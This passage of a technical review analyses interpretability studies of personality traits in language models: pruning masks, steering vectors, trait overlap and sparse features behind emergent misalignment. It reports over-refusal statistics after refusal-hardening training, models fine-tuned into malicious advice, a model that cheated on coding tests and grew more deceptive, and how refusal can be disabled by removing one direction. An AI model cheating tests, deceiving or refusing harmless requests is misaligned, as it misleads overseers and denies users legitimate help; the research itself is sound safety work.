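| Prompt | 45.5 | 47.5 | 63.5 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 52.5 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary mask | 59.5 | 65.5 | 87.5 |
| Contrastive mask | 60.5 | 69.5 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The masks clearly beat prompting, also on Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 14B, and fine-tuning did better still. The extra gain from contrastive masks is less certain. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 questions per test. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points for scores near 60%, so the one-point gain for power-seeking could easily be chance.

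The best setting deleted 60% of the weights and produced the intended type on the Myers–Briggs questionnaire for 12 of 16 types. Most failures involved the pairs whose masks differed least. With Wanda, the count fell from 11 types at 40% deletion to 7 at 60%.

Ye and colleagues report a loss in general ability of at most 1.6%, but their results include a slightly larger one. With the SparseGPT variant, Llama 3 8B fell from 37.8 to 36.2% on MMLU and from 67.5 to 65.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The MMLU result is weak evidence that knowledge survived, because the intact model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

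### Persona-Pruner

*Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) deletes whole MLP neurons to make role-playing models that take little compute to run, for example for the many minor characters in a game. It chooses the neurons by training. For each persona, a larger model rewrites about 20,000 ordinary answers in the character's voice. Every neuron in the small model gets an adjustable score, and only the top-scoring neurons in each layer stay active. Training adjusts the scores, but not the weights, so that the reduced model predicts the rewritten answers well. Unlike the models in Ye and colleagues' study, the reduced model still has the persona's description in its prompt.

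The table shows the results before any retraining of the weights. A judge scored role-play from 0 to 100. PIQA tests physical common sense with two options per question, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| Neurons deleted | Role-play, Llama 3.2 3B | PIQA | Role-play, Llama 3.1 8B | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 76% | 89 | 81% |
| 25% | 81 | 71% | 83 | 75% |
| 50% | 53 | 64% | 68 | 68% |

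At 25% the persona is almost intact, while general-purpose pruning of a similar size scored at most 48. Much of that gap comes from the text used to choose the neurons. When Kim and colleagues learned a mask from ordinary answers, the 3B model scored 32.5 on their own role-play test, compared with 80.2 when they learned it from answers in the character's voice. At 50% the persona degrades badly without retraining the weights. Retraining brought the 8B model's score back to 80. PIQA scores fell at both levels.

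They conclude that different personas occupy distinct subnetworks. A single mask learned from ten personas together did worse for each persona than that persona's own mask, and personas with similar descriptions tended to have similar masks. When they repeated the search with different random seeds, the overlaps between pairs of personas had a correlation of 0.99. The same pairs therefore came out as similar each time, but each persona may not have been assigned the same neurons.

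### Why a working mask does not show where a trait is

If a trait survives masking, the remaining parts are sufficient to produce it, but they may not be necessary. If either of two mechanisms can produce extraversion, two experimenters could each find a different "extraversion subnetwork", and the two might share only the parts needed for grammar. A mask could even keep a backup unit of the kind described earlier, which did little until the mask removed the unit that normally produces the trait.

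Masking also has a difficulty that steering doesn't, because it changes behaviour only by deleting weights. An "introvert subnetwork" contains only weights from the full model, which wasn't introverted. The deleted weights may have been holding introversion back, or the damage from deleting them may have shifted the model's style toward what the questionnaire counts as introverted. General damage can't be the whole explanation, since different masks produced different personality types, but a mask of the same size computed from neutral text would show how much it contributes.

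In one causal test, Ye and colleagues applied the mask for the type INFP to Llama 3 8B, whose usual type is ENFJ, and then restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring most attention matrices made little difference, but restoring one MLP matrix in layer 3 changed the questionnaire score for perceiving against judging from 15–4 to 6–13. The deletions in that matrix were therefore necessary for this mask's effect, but the test doesn't show that the weights the mask kept are necessary for introversion in the intact model.

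A learned mask can create a trait as well as locate one, because choosing among hundreds of thousands of neurons with 20,000 examples is a form of training. Qwen2.5-3B's role-play score rose from 46 to 81 after Kim and colleagues deleted a quarter of its MLP neurons and left the remaining weights unchanged. A mask that only preserved existing mechanisms would be unlikely to raise the score that much.

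To test whether particular neurons are necessary for a persona, one could delete from the intact model only the neurons that its mask keeps and the other personas' masks drop. If the model then loses that persona but keeps the others, that persona specifically depends on those neurons. Neither team reports this experiment.

### Can training concentrate a trait?

All these studies examine finished models, but researchers can also train a model to have compact mechanisms from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

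Sparse weights also tie the model to particular axes of the residual stream, because the rotations that leave an ordinary transformer's behaviour unchanged would make many of the zero weights nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading a property over many of them.

The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well while holding everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. The quotation mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the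 end of the string. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

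Neither study tested a trait. Choosing a quotation mark has one right answer that depends on one earlier token, while sycophancy affects what a model says over whole conversations and may involve many judgements. Sparser weights also make a model of a given size less capable. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ones. They have early results on training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, which might eventually allow a test on traits.

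*Gradient Routing* (2024) concerns a more targeted idea, masking gradients to localise computation. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In the simplest version of a masked update,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x),$$

the mask $m(x)$ determines which weights the example $x$ may change. One could reserve a block of neurons for sycophantic examples and later delete the block. For traits, this should count as an untested proposal. It would require someone to label the examples that teach the trait, and any that slipped through would teach it to the rest of the model. Labelling would be especially hard for a trait such as politeness, which shows in almost everything a chat model writes.

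### Can training spread a trait out?

Developers want some traits, such as refusal, to be hard to remove. In many models, removing one direction from the activations is enough to disable refusal, even though several directions are involved in it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train models to keep refusing after such a removal. They find a direction that refusal depends on, block it, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. Then they look for the next direction, block both, and repeat for ten rounds. They also train the model to stay close to its original answers on harmless requests.

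In Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0 to 1%. In a comparison model, each round of training had blocked only the newest direction. That model also acquired several directions that could trigger refusal, but blocking all ten raised the share it answered to 97%. Having several directions therefore makes refusal hard to remove only if they work independently of each other.

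This redundancy is across directions rather than units, so a trait that involves thousands of neurons can still be disabled by removing a single direction if they all act through it. Counting directions also has limits. The last five directions that the method found in Llama 3 8B were barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that refusal had partly moved to nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction captures.

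The training had little effect on general ability, but some models became too cautious. The share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests they answered fell from 98% to 92% for Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B.

In general, a trait that is easy to edit is also easy to remove. Suppose a trait has five mechanisms, and an edit disables each of them independently with a probability of one half. If the trait needs all five, it disappears with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. If any one of them is enough, it disappears with probability $0.5^5$, or 3%. A developer might want sycophancy to need all five mechanisms and refusal to need only one of them. But a trait that is easy for the developer to edit is also easy for anyone else with access to the weights to edit. And if the developer later finds that the model refuses too much, they have to correct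 several independent mechanisms instead of one.

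## Can a trait be separated from other traits?

An engineer who makes a model less sycophantic usually wants to leave its warmth and conscientiousness unchanged. A trait concentrated in a few neurons is not necessarily easy to isolate in this way, because two traits can depend on the same ten neurons, or on entirely different neurons that affect the same behaviour.

### Overlap in units, in direction and in behaviour

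Suppose two trait directions are combinations of a few features that are at right angles to each other. Each row of the table shows a possible pair of traits, with each trait's weight on each of four features.

| Trait A | Trait B | Features in both | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

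Every trait in the table is equally sparse. The traits (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) use the same two features, but their cosine is zero because the products 1 and −1 cancel. Deleting either of the two features would damage both traits. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't show that two traits use separate features.

It doesn't show that they are separate in behaviour either. To a first approximation, steering along $v_A$ changes the score for trait B by

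$$g_B \cdot v_A,$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the residual stream. The formula does not contain $v_B$ at all. Take $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$, and suppose that $g_A = (1, 0.5)$ and $g_B = (0.5, 1)$. Steering along $v_A$ then raises trait A by 1 and trait B by 0.5, although the two vectors are at right angles.

Changing A alone requires a vector that has no effect on B, such as $u_A = (1, -0.5)$, which raises A by 0.75. The vector that changes only B is $u_B = (-0.5, 1)$. These two vectors are far from orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.8. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* described a possible real case, in which five nearly orthogonal vectors all made the model ask fewer questions.

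### Making trait vectors orthogonal

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B towards and away from each Big Five trait, then repeated the experiment with steering vectors they had made exactly orthogonal. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to interview questions from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table gives the absolute difference in ratings between steering towards a trait and steering away from it, averaged over the five target traits.

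| Model and vectors | Change in the target trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama, orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral, orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Steering Llama towards openness, for example, raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. The last column shows the largest of four changes, so it exaggerates the typical side effect. Still, when a side effect is as large as the intended effect, the traits are far from independently controlled, and making the vectors orthogonal reduced the side effect only slightly.

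This kind of orthogonalisation could hardly have had a larger effect, because it barely changes the vectors. If every pair among five vectors has a cosine of 0.3, each orthogonalised vector has a cosine of 0.97 with its original. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, that figure is still 0.91. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also found that orthogonalising trait vectors had a negligible effect on behaviour.

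The two studies describe the original vectors differently, but both descriptions could fit the same vectors. Bhandari and colleagues report substantial overlap between the Big Five directions, whereas *Persona Trait Independence* calls such vectors nearly orthogonal, with an effective rank of 97 to 99%. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors spans, here as a share of the number of vectors. Under the usual definition, five vectors would score 97% even if every pair had a cosine of 0.3. The effective rank was only 85% for a list of traits that did not come from psychology, so how independent traits look depends partly on how the list was chosen.

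Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that orthogonal vectors make the text less fluent. But their fluency baseline comes from their group's earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), and fluency was about as low with partial orthogonalisation as with full. Some other difference between the studies may therefore explain the drop.

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered the Big Five traits in 13 models and concluded that steering affects the target trait most. Their measure of leakage, or change in the other traits, can't support this, because it averages correlations between trait scores as steering gets stronger, and a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. If the target rises from 2 to 5 while another trait rises in step with it from 3.0 to 3.1, the correlation is 1, the same as the target's correlation with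 itself. Better evidence that the target responds differently is that 96% of target scores changed roughly linearly with steering strength, compared with 56% of the other scores.

In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, and so do extraversion and openness. When steered, the 13 models only partly matched this pattern. Steering reproduced the link between agreeableness and conscientiousness in 10 models and the link between agreeableness and low neuroticism in nine, but it reproduced the link between extraversion and openness in only four and the link between conscientiousness and low neuroticism in only one.

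### The space that 240 traits span

Lu and colleagues looked at many more traits, 240 in all, such as "acerbic" and "methodical". The table gives the number of principal components that account for 70% of the variation among their trait vectors, and the number for the vectors for characters, or roles, described earlier.

| Model | Components for traits | Components for roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
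| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 19 |

If the 240 trait vectors pointed in random directions, reaching 70% would take about 150 components. Some of this difference comes from the list of traits, which contains near-synonyms such as "calm", "serious" and "solemn".

The first trait component runs from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". It is similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.81 between the traits' positions in different models. The first role component runs from evaluators, reviewers and consultants to bards, ghosts and leviathans. It is even more consistent across models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant is almost at the consultants' end of this component, but well inside the range on each of the next nine.

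Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first role component as similarity to the Assistant. They define an Assistant Axis directly as the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it fully plays a role. The cosine similarity between this axis and the first role component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The first trait component may come partly from the persona-vector method, which Lu and colleagues used for the traits. A persona vector captures every difference between the two sets of answers, so the vector for "flippant" includes whatever changes when the model departs from its usual manner. The vectors for "bitter" and "manic" would include the same change. The traits could then look related because they are all unusual for the Assistant, even if the model produces them in different ways.

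### One direction that changes several traits

Steering along the Assistant Axis changes how models behave. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, the models took on roles more fully. Asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but with steering it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a character who would.

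Steering changes several traits at once most clearly in base models, which have not yet had chat training. Lu and colleagues gave base models the opening "I would describe myself as" and steered them towards the Assistant persona. Gemma's continuations then mentioned more agreeable traits, such as "friendly" and "kind", and fewer extraverted or neurotic ones. Llama's mentioned more agreeable traits and fewer associated with openness.

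Bhandari and colleagues found a different pattern. Raising openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and lowered neuroticism. The Assistant Axis links agreeableness with less extraversion in one model and less openness in the other. The models and tests differ, but the two results are hard to explain with a single shared dimension.

A model's position on the Assistant Axis also only partly predicts how often it gives harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that has been playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one that has been playing an angel. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate.

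Traits can still be distinct when a few shared components hold 70% of the variation. Suppose two trait vectors each have 70% of their squared length in these components and are identical there. If their remaining parts are orthogonal, the vectors have a cosine of 0.7, and each has a separate part more than half as long as the whole vector. That part could affect behaviour, because components that hold a lot of variation do not always control a trait. In Frising and Balcells' experiments with the Big Five, steering along the directions of greatest variation did not work.

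### Do different personas use different coordinates?

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared coordinates instead of directions. The study covered 14 personas: five ethical theories, the Big Five personality traits and four political positions. For each persona, the researchers gave three open models 300 statements that fit it and 300 that didn't, and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

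The last third of the layers best separated statements that fit a persona from statements that didn't. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the separation score rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last, on a scale from 0 (overlapping groups) to 1 (fully distinct groups). But in Blas and colleagues' experiments, steering generally worked best near the middle layers, so the layer where a trait is easiest to read may be a poor place to change it.

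Cintas and colleagues then searched Llama's last layer for the coordinates with the most unusual values on statements that fit a persona. The table shows how many of the 4,096 coordinates the search selected for every persona in a topic, and how many it selected for only one persona. The last column gives the number of unique coordinates expected by chance.

| Topic | Selected for every persona | Selected for one persona only | Unique by chance |
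|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (5 personas) | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 | 22 |
| Personality (5) | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 | 64 |
| Politics (4) | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 | 201 |

They conclude that ethical views share many coordinates, while political views are more distinct. But unrelated sets could produce much the same counts if they were large enough. If each of $n$ personas had a random set containing a share $s$ of the coordinates, a share $s^n$ would be in every set and $s(1-s)^{n-1}$ would be in one particular set only. This matches the numbers of shared coordinates in the table if $s$ is 71% for ethics, 60% for personality and 55% for politics. With those values, the expected numbers of unique coordinates all fall within the observed ranges. The difference between ethics and politics may therefore reflect only the size and number of the sets.

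The search distinguished agreeable statements from disagreeable ones almost perfectly, with a precision of 0.997 (the share of the statements it picked out that were agreeable). But its precision was only 0.42 when distinguishing agreeable statements from those that fit the other four personality traits.

Only four personas stood out reliably from the others in their topic: neuroticism, moral nihilism, opposition to immigration and opposition to LGBTQ rights. These are arguably the personas developers would least want an Assistant to express. This pattern fits a shared dimension like Lu and colleagues' first trait component, on which agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness could look much alike. However, the models in this experiment only read the statements, and Cintas and colleagues did not test the effect of changing any coordinates.

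### The same trait under another persona

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model is acting as its default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, repeats the extraction after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes materially with the persona, and the changes are consistent across traits and personas. They are associated with differences in how steering affects behaviour and how well probes work. A probe built on the Assistant persona may therefore get worse as the model moves away from that persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

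How much steering is weakened depends on the angle between the two personas' vectors for the trait. Suppose the Assistant's assertiveness vector has a cosine of 0.6 with a pirate persona's own assertiveness vector. Steering the pirate with the Assistant's vector then moves the activation 0.6 of the vector's length along the pirate's own direction and 0.8 of its length perpendicular to it. Doubling the strength would more than make up for the shortfall along the pirate's direction, but it would also double the perpendicular movement.

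Some internal directions keep their meaning across personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. According to Beckmann and Butlin, when the model is the Assistant, the preference direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing, so it still measures preference, but now the persona's. A persona can thus change how active a fixed direction is, or it can change the direction itself. Only the second change makes the old vector point the wrong way.

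When a model plays a persona, it still uses the features that bring out the Assistant's characteristic traits, but generally less often. Danilov and colleagues found that these features were active in an average of 82% of samples when Gemma 3 4B answered as the Assistant, and 57% when it played a persona. One early feature, which makes the model describe itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona, although only one of the four personas is a machine.

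A count of the units behind a trait needs to state which personas it covers. Suppose assertiveness uses 1,000 neurons under each of ten personas, including the Assistant and a pirate. All ten personas share 400 of these neurons, and the other 600 are different for each persona. The count could then be 1,000 for the Assistant, 400 for neurons used by all ten personas, or 6,400 for neurons used by at least one. An engineer who disabled the Assistant's 1,000 neurons would leave 600 of the pirate's working.

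But a vector can change direction while still using the same units. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two units in different proportions. Similarly, the three attention heads described in the previous section were the same for all six personas, but the vectors that passed through them differed. No one has shown whether the trait vectors that change with the persona come from different neurons or from the same neurons in different proportions.

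### Shared dimensions or correlated measurements?

One explanation for these results is that models produce all traits from a few shared dimensions, such as calm versus reactive, just as a screen produces all its colours from red, green and blue. If so, an engineer could set at most as many traits independently as there are dimensions. With four dimensions, for example, setting four traits independently would determine all the others.

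Another explanation is that the traits are distinct but the methods for extracting and measuring them fail to separate them. A prompt that asks for an agreeable answer may also produce a calm one, and a judge will rate a calm, friendly answer low on neuroticism as well as high on agreeableness. If two traits usually occur together in the training data, their vectors would also share a component, even if the model could produce each trait alone.

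The consistent first component in three models and the broad effects of the Assistant Axis favour shared dimensions. The influence of the trait list and the angel and demon example favour distinct traits. A mixture seems most likely, with a strong dimension for similarity to the Assistant, perhaps a few other shared ones, and a separate part for each trait. To test this, one can split each trait vector $v_t$ into a part in the shared components and a remainder,

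$$v_t = \sum_k a_{tk}\,s_k + r_t,$$

rescale both parts to the same length, and steer with each. If $r_t$ alone produces the trait with fewer side effects, the trait is at least partly distinct. If only the shared part works, it isn't. None of these studies steered with the two parts separately. The test would also need measurements that don't rely on one judge's impression of the same answer, such as how often the model apologises or changes its mind.

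Whichever explanation is right, larger side effects are harder to cancel. Suppose that a vector for trait A raises A by 3 points and B by 1.5, and that a vector for trait B raises B by 3 points and A by 1.5. Raising A by 3 points without changing B requires adding 1.33 times the vector for A and subtracting 0.67 times the vector for B, which is probably feasible. If each side effect is instead 2.9 points, close to what Bhandari and colleagues measured, the same result requires adding about 15 times the vector for A and subtracting about 15 times the vector for B. The model would almost certainly become incoherent at much smaller multiples.

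## Do sparse features help to find traits that were not named in advance?

Researchers named and described the traits in the previous sections before looking for them. But developers also need to notice traits that nobody thought to describe, especially those that appear by accident during training. They can look for these by running two versions of a model on the same prompts, finding the SAE features that are more active in the later version, and checking what those features respond to. A short list of features can suggest what changed, whereas a dense difference between the two models consists of thousands of numbers and is harder to interpret.

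### How far a list of names gets

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the persona-vector recipe to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Of these traits, 17 were for clinicians, eight for primary-school teachers and nine for agents, and 19 were general. They sorted the traits by a judge's score out of 100 without steering and by how much the strongest steering raised that score.

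| Label | Rule | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Starts at 70 or more and gains at most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Starts below 70 and gains at least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Starts below 70 and gains at most 10, or gives no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

All nine agent traits, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", were natural in both models. Exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, sycophancy and hallucination, gained most from steering. When the team steered pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B, 40 of the 171 pairs left both traits much weaker than when each was steered alone. All 40 combined two steerable traits.

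The labels are weaker evidence about the inside of the models than they seem. A trait that scores 95 before steering can gain only five points, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether subtracting the vector would reduce the trait. The score without steering predicts the label for about 90% of traits, so reading ordinary answers could produce most of the inventory. The team also did not steer with random vectors, so some of the gains, particularly for hallucination, may come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait direction.

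The trait "evil" shows a more basic limit, because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers from which to compute a vector. Zeng and colleagues therefore extracted the vector from a publicly available version fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average score for evil to 62. The model still refused in some cases, after stating in its written reasoning that the content was becoming harmful.

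So a trait can be hard to extract even when the model responds to a vector for it. The extraction method requires a name for the trait and a model that will show it, and a developer looking for a hidden trait may have neither.

### A trait that appeared by accident

Emergent misalignment is a trait that researchers found without looking for it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The paper, from a team at OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on 6,000 bad answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

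To find what had changed inside the model, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on a middle layer of GPT-4o as the model was before chat training.

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature they computed the change in average activation,

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{after}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{before}).$$

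2. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that made it most misaligned.
4. For each of the 40, they found the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They then kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

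The most effective feature, which the team calls the toxic persona, ranked tenth by increase in activation. None of the nine features ranked above it was among the final ten, so the ranking alone would not have singled it out. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to prompts that try to bypass safety training by giving the model a new persona. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer in the style of a comic-book villain, and steering misaligned models away from it made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine features in the final ten respond to sarcasm or satire.

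The team also found that steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its prediction error on every set of bad advice and raised it on almost every set of good advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the error partly by strengthening this feature, which also makes the model take on the persona's other habits.

### Detection and repair

Among the models tested, the change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it was more deceptive than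 a comparison model on other tests.

A rise in such a feature does not always mean that a model has become misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) collected the web documents that most activated each of 23 misalignment features in open models, then fine-tuned the models on them. The corresponding feature rose in 21 of the 23 cases. But they tested behaviour for three of the features and found that human-written documents produced little misalignment, much of it accompanied by incoherent text.

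The OpenAI team repaired a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on only about 120 examples of secure code for 35 steps, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, lowered the score to 0.5%. Both repairs were ordinary fine-tuning and did not use the SAE, but the SAE showed a difference that was barely visible in the scores. In the model repaired with health advice, the toxic persona was still more active than in the original model. That model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

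The team already knew which behaviour they were looking for. To see how much they had relied on that knowledge, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read descriptions of the top 100 features would have seen all four, but would still have had to recognise them as relevant. Vetter and colleagues sorted the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each of their comparisons. Most were unrelated to alignment, and many concerned the structure of conversations or particular tokens. The steering test also requires a way to score the behaviour, which is not available when the trait is unknown.

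### One feature, or the largest part of many?

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. In each, they hand-picked 25 to 39 candidates from the features that had shifted most, and steered with them one at a time. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers from steering with a single feature while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. It also shows the highest rate from fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice.

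| Model | Candidates that caused misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The choice of features matters. In the three smaller models, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2 to 5% of the time, while random features from the same pool did so at most 0.2% of the time on average. Vetter and colleagues do not report this comparison for Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result.

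These experiments do not show that misalignment is a single feature. Both teams steered each feature as strongly as they could while keeping the output coherent, rather than by the amount that fine-tuning had raised it. The results therefore show how strongly a feature can affect misalignment, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment it had caused. In Gemma 3, steering with one feature produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so steering cannot simply have reproduced the effect of fine-tuning.

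Several findings suggest that emergent misalignment involves more than one feature. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a satire feature did produce falsehoods. Steering with any single feature did not produce the same mix of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models showed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that several of the features whose activation fell most during fine-tuning respond to helpful assistants and contribute to aligned behaviour. Vetter and colleagues repaired models by strengthening such features. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3%. Suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 or Qwen did not reliably repair the model.

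The most direct test comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They chose a small set $K$ of features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, and fine-tuned the model with a penalty on increases in those features:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k \in K} \text{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{new}} - f_k^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero unless a feature rises above its level in the original model. For features that fall when a model becomes misaligned, it applies to decreases instead. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. It also raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad answers in the training data, with a 4% relative loss on that task.

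When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, however, the misalignment returned despite the penalty. Their evidence suggests that it came back through other features or layers. The blocked features seem to be the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one. This fits a trait made of a few large parts and many smaller or backup ones better than a trait made of one feature.

The trait may also be low-dimensional without being sparse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, and finds that fine-tuning on bad data uses them. It uses random sets of directions with the same dimension as the control.

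### From a feature to a prompt

Once a comparison has turned up a suspicious feature, the next step is to find situations in which it affects behaviour. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, developed a search that could help, though they used it to suppress traits that already had names. They looked for prompts of eight tokens that move the model away from a trait direction $v$. If $e(t)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and question, the search maximises

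$$-\frac{e(t)\cdot v}{\lVert e(t)\rVert},$$

with a penalty for text that the model finds improbable. It keeps 100 candidate prompts, uses gradients to suggest which tokens to replace, and repeats this 1,000 times. In one version, $v$ is the usual dense difference of averages. In the other, it combines the 20 SAE features whose activation differs most between examples with and without the trait.

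The table gives the percentage of undesirable answers. The last column averages over three models and three traits: sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for short-term rewards.

| Method | Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5 | 62.4 |
| Hand-written prompt | 70.5 | 55.5 |
| Steering with the dense vector | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Prompt found with the dense vector | 49.9 | 45.8 |
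| Prompt found with 20 features | 49.8 | 46.4 |

A search guided by a random direction did no better than no intervention on sycophancy, so the trait direction matters. But the sparse version has no overall advantage over the dense one. The sycophancy scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Choosing at random between the two possible answers would also score 50%. Some prompts contained the letter "B" when the sycophantic answer was usually "A", which may simply have made the model more likely to write "B". Many prompts are unreadable, such as "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena", so we learn little from them about when the trait would appear in practice.

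For an unknown trait, one would reverse the sign and search for realistic prompts that activate the suspicious feature. The model's answers might then show what the feature does. The OpenAI team left open whether its features could help to build such a test. Saini and colleagues did not try it, and their method also needs labelled examples of the trait to choose the features. Comparing two models would supply the features without labelled examples.

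### What a search over features misses

A search that tests one feature at a time can miss a trait that is spread over many. Suppose that a trait direction is an equal mix of $n$ features at right angles to each other:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n).$$

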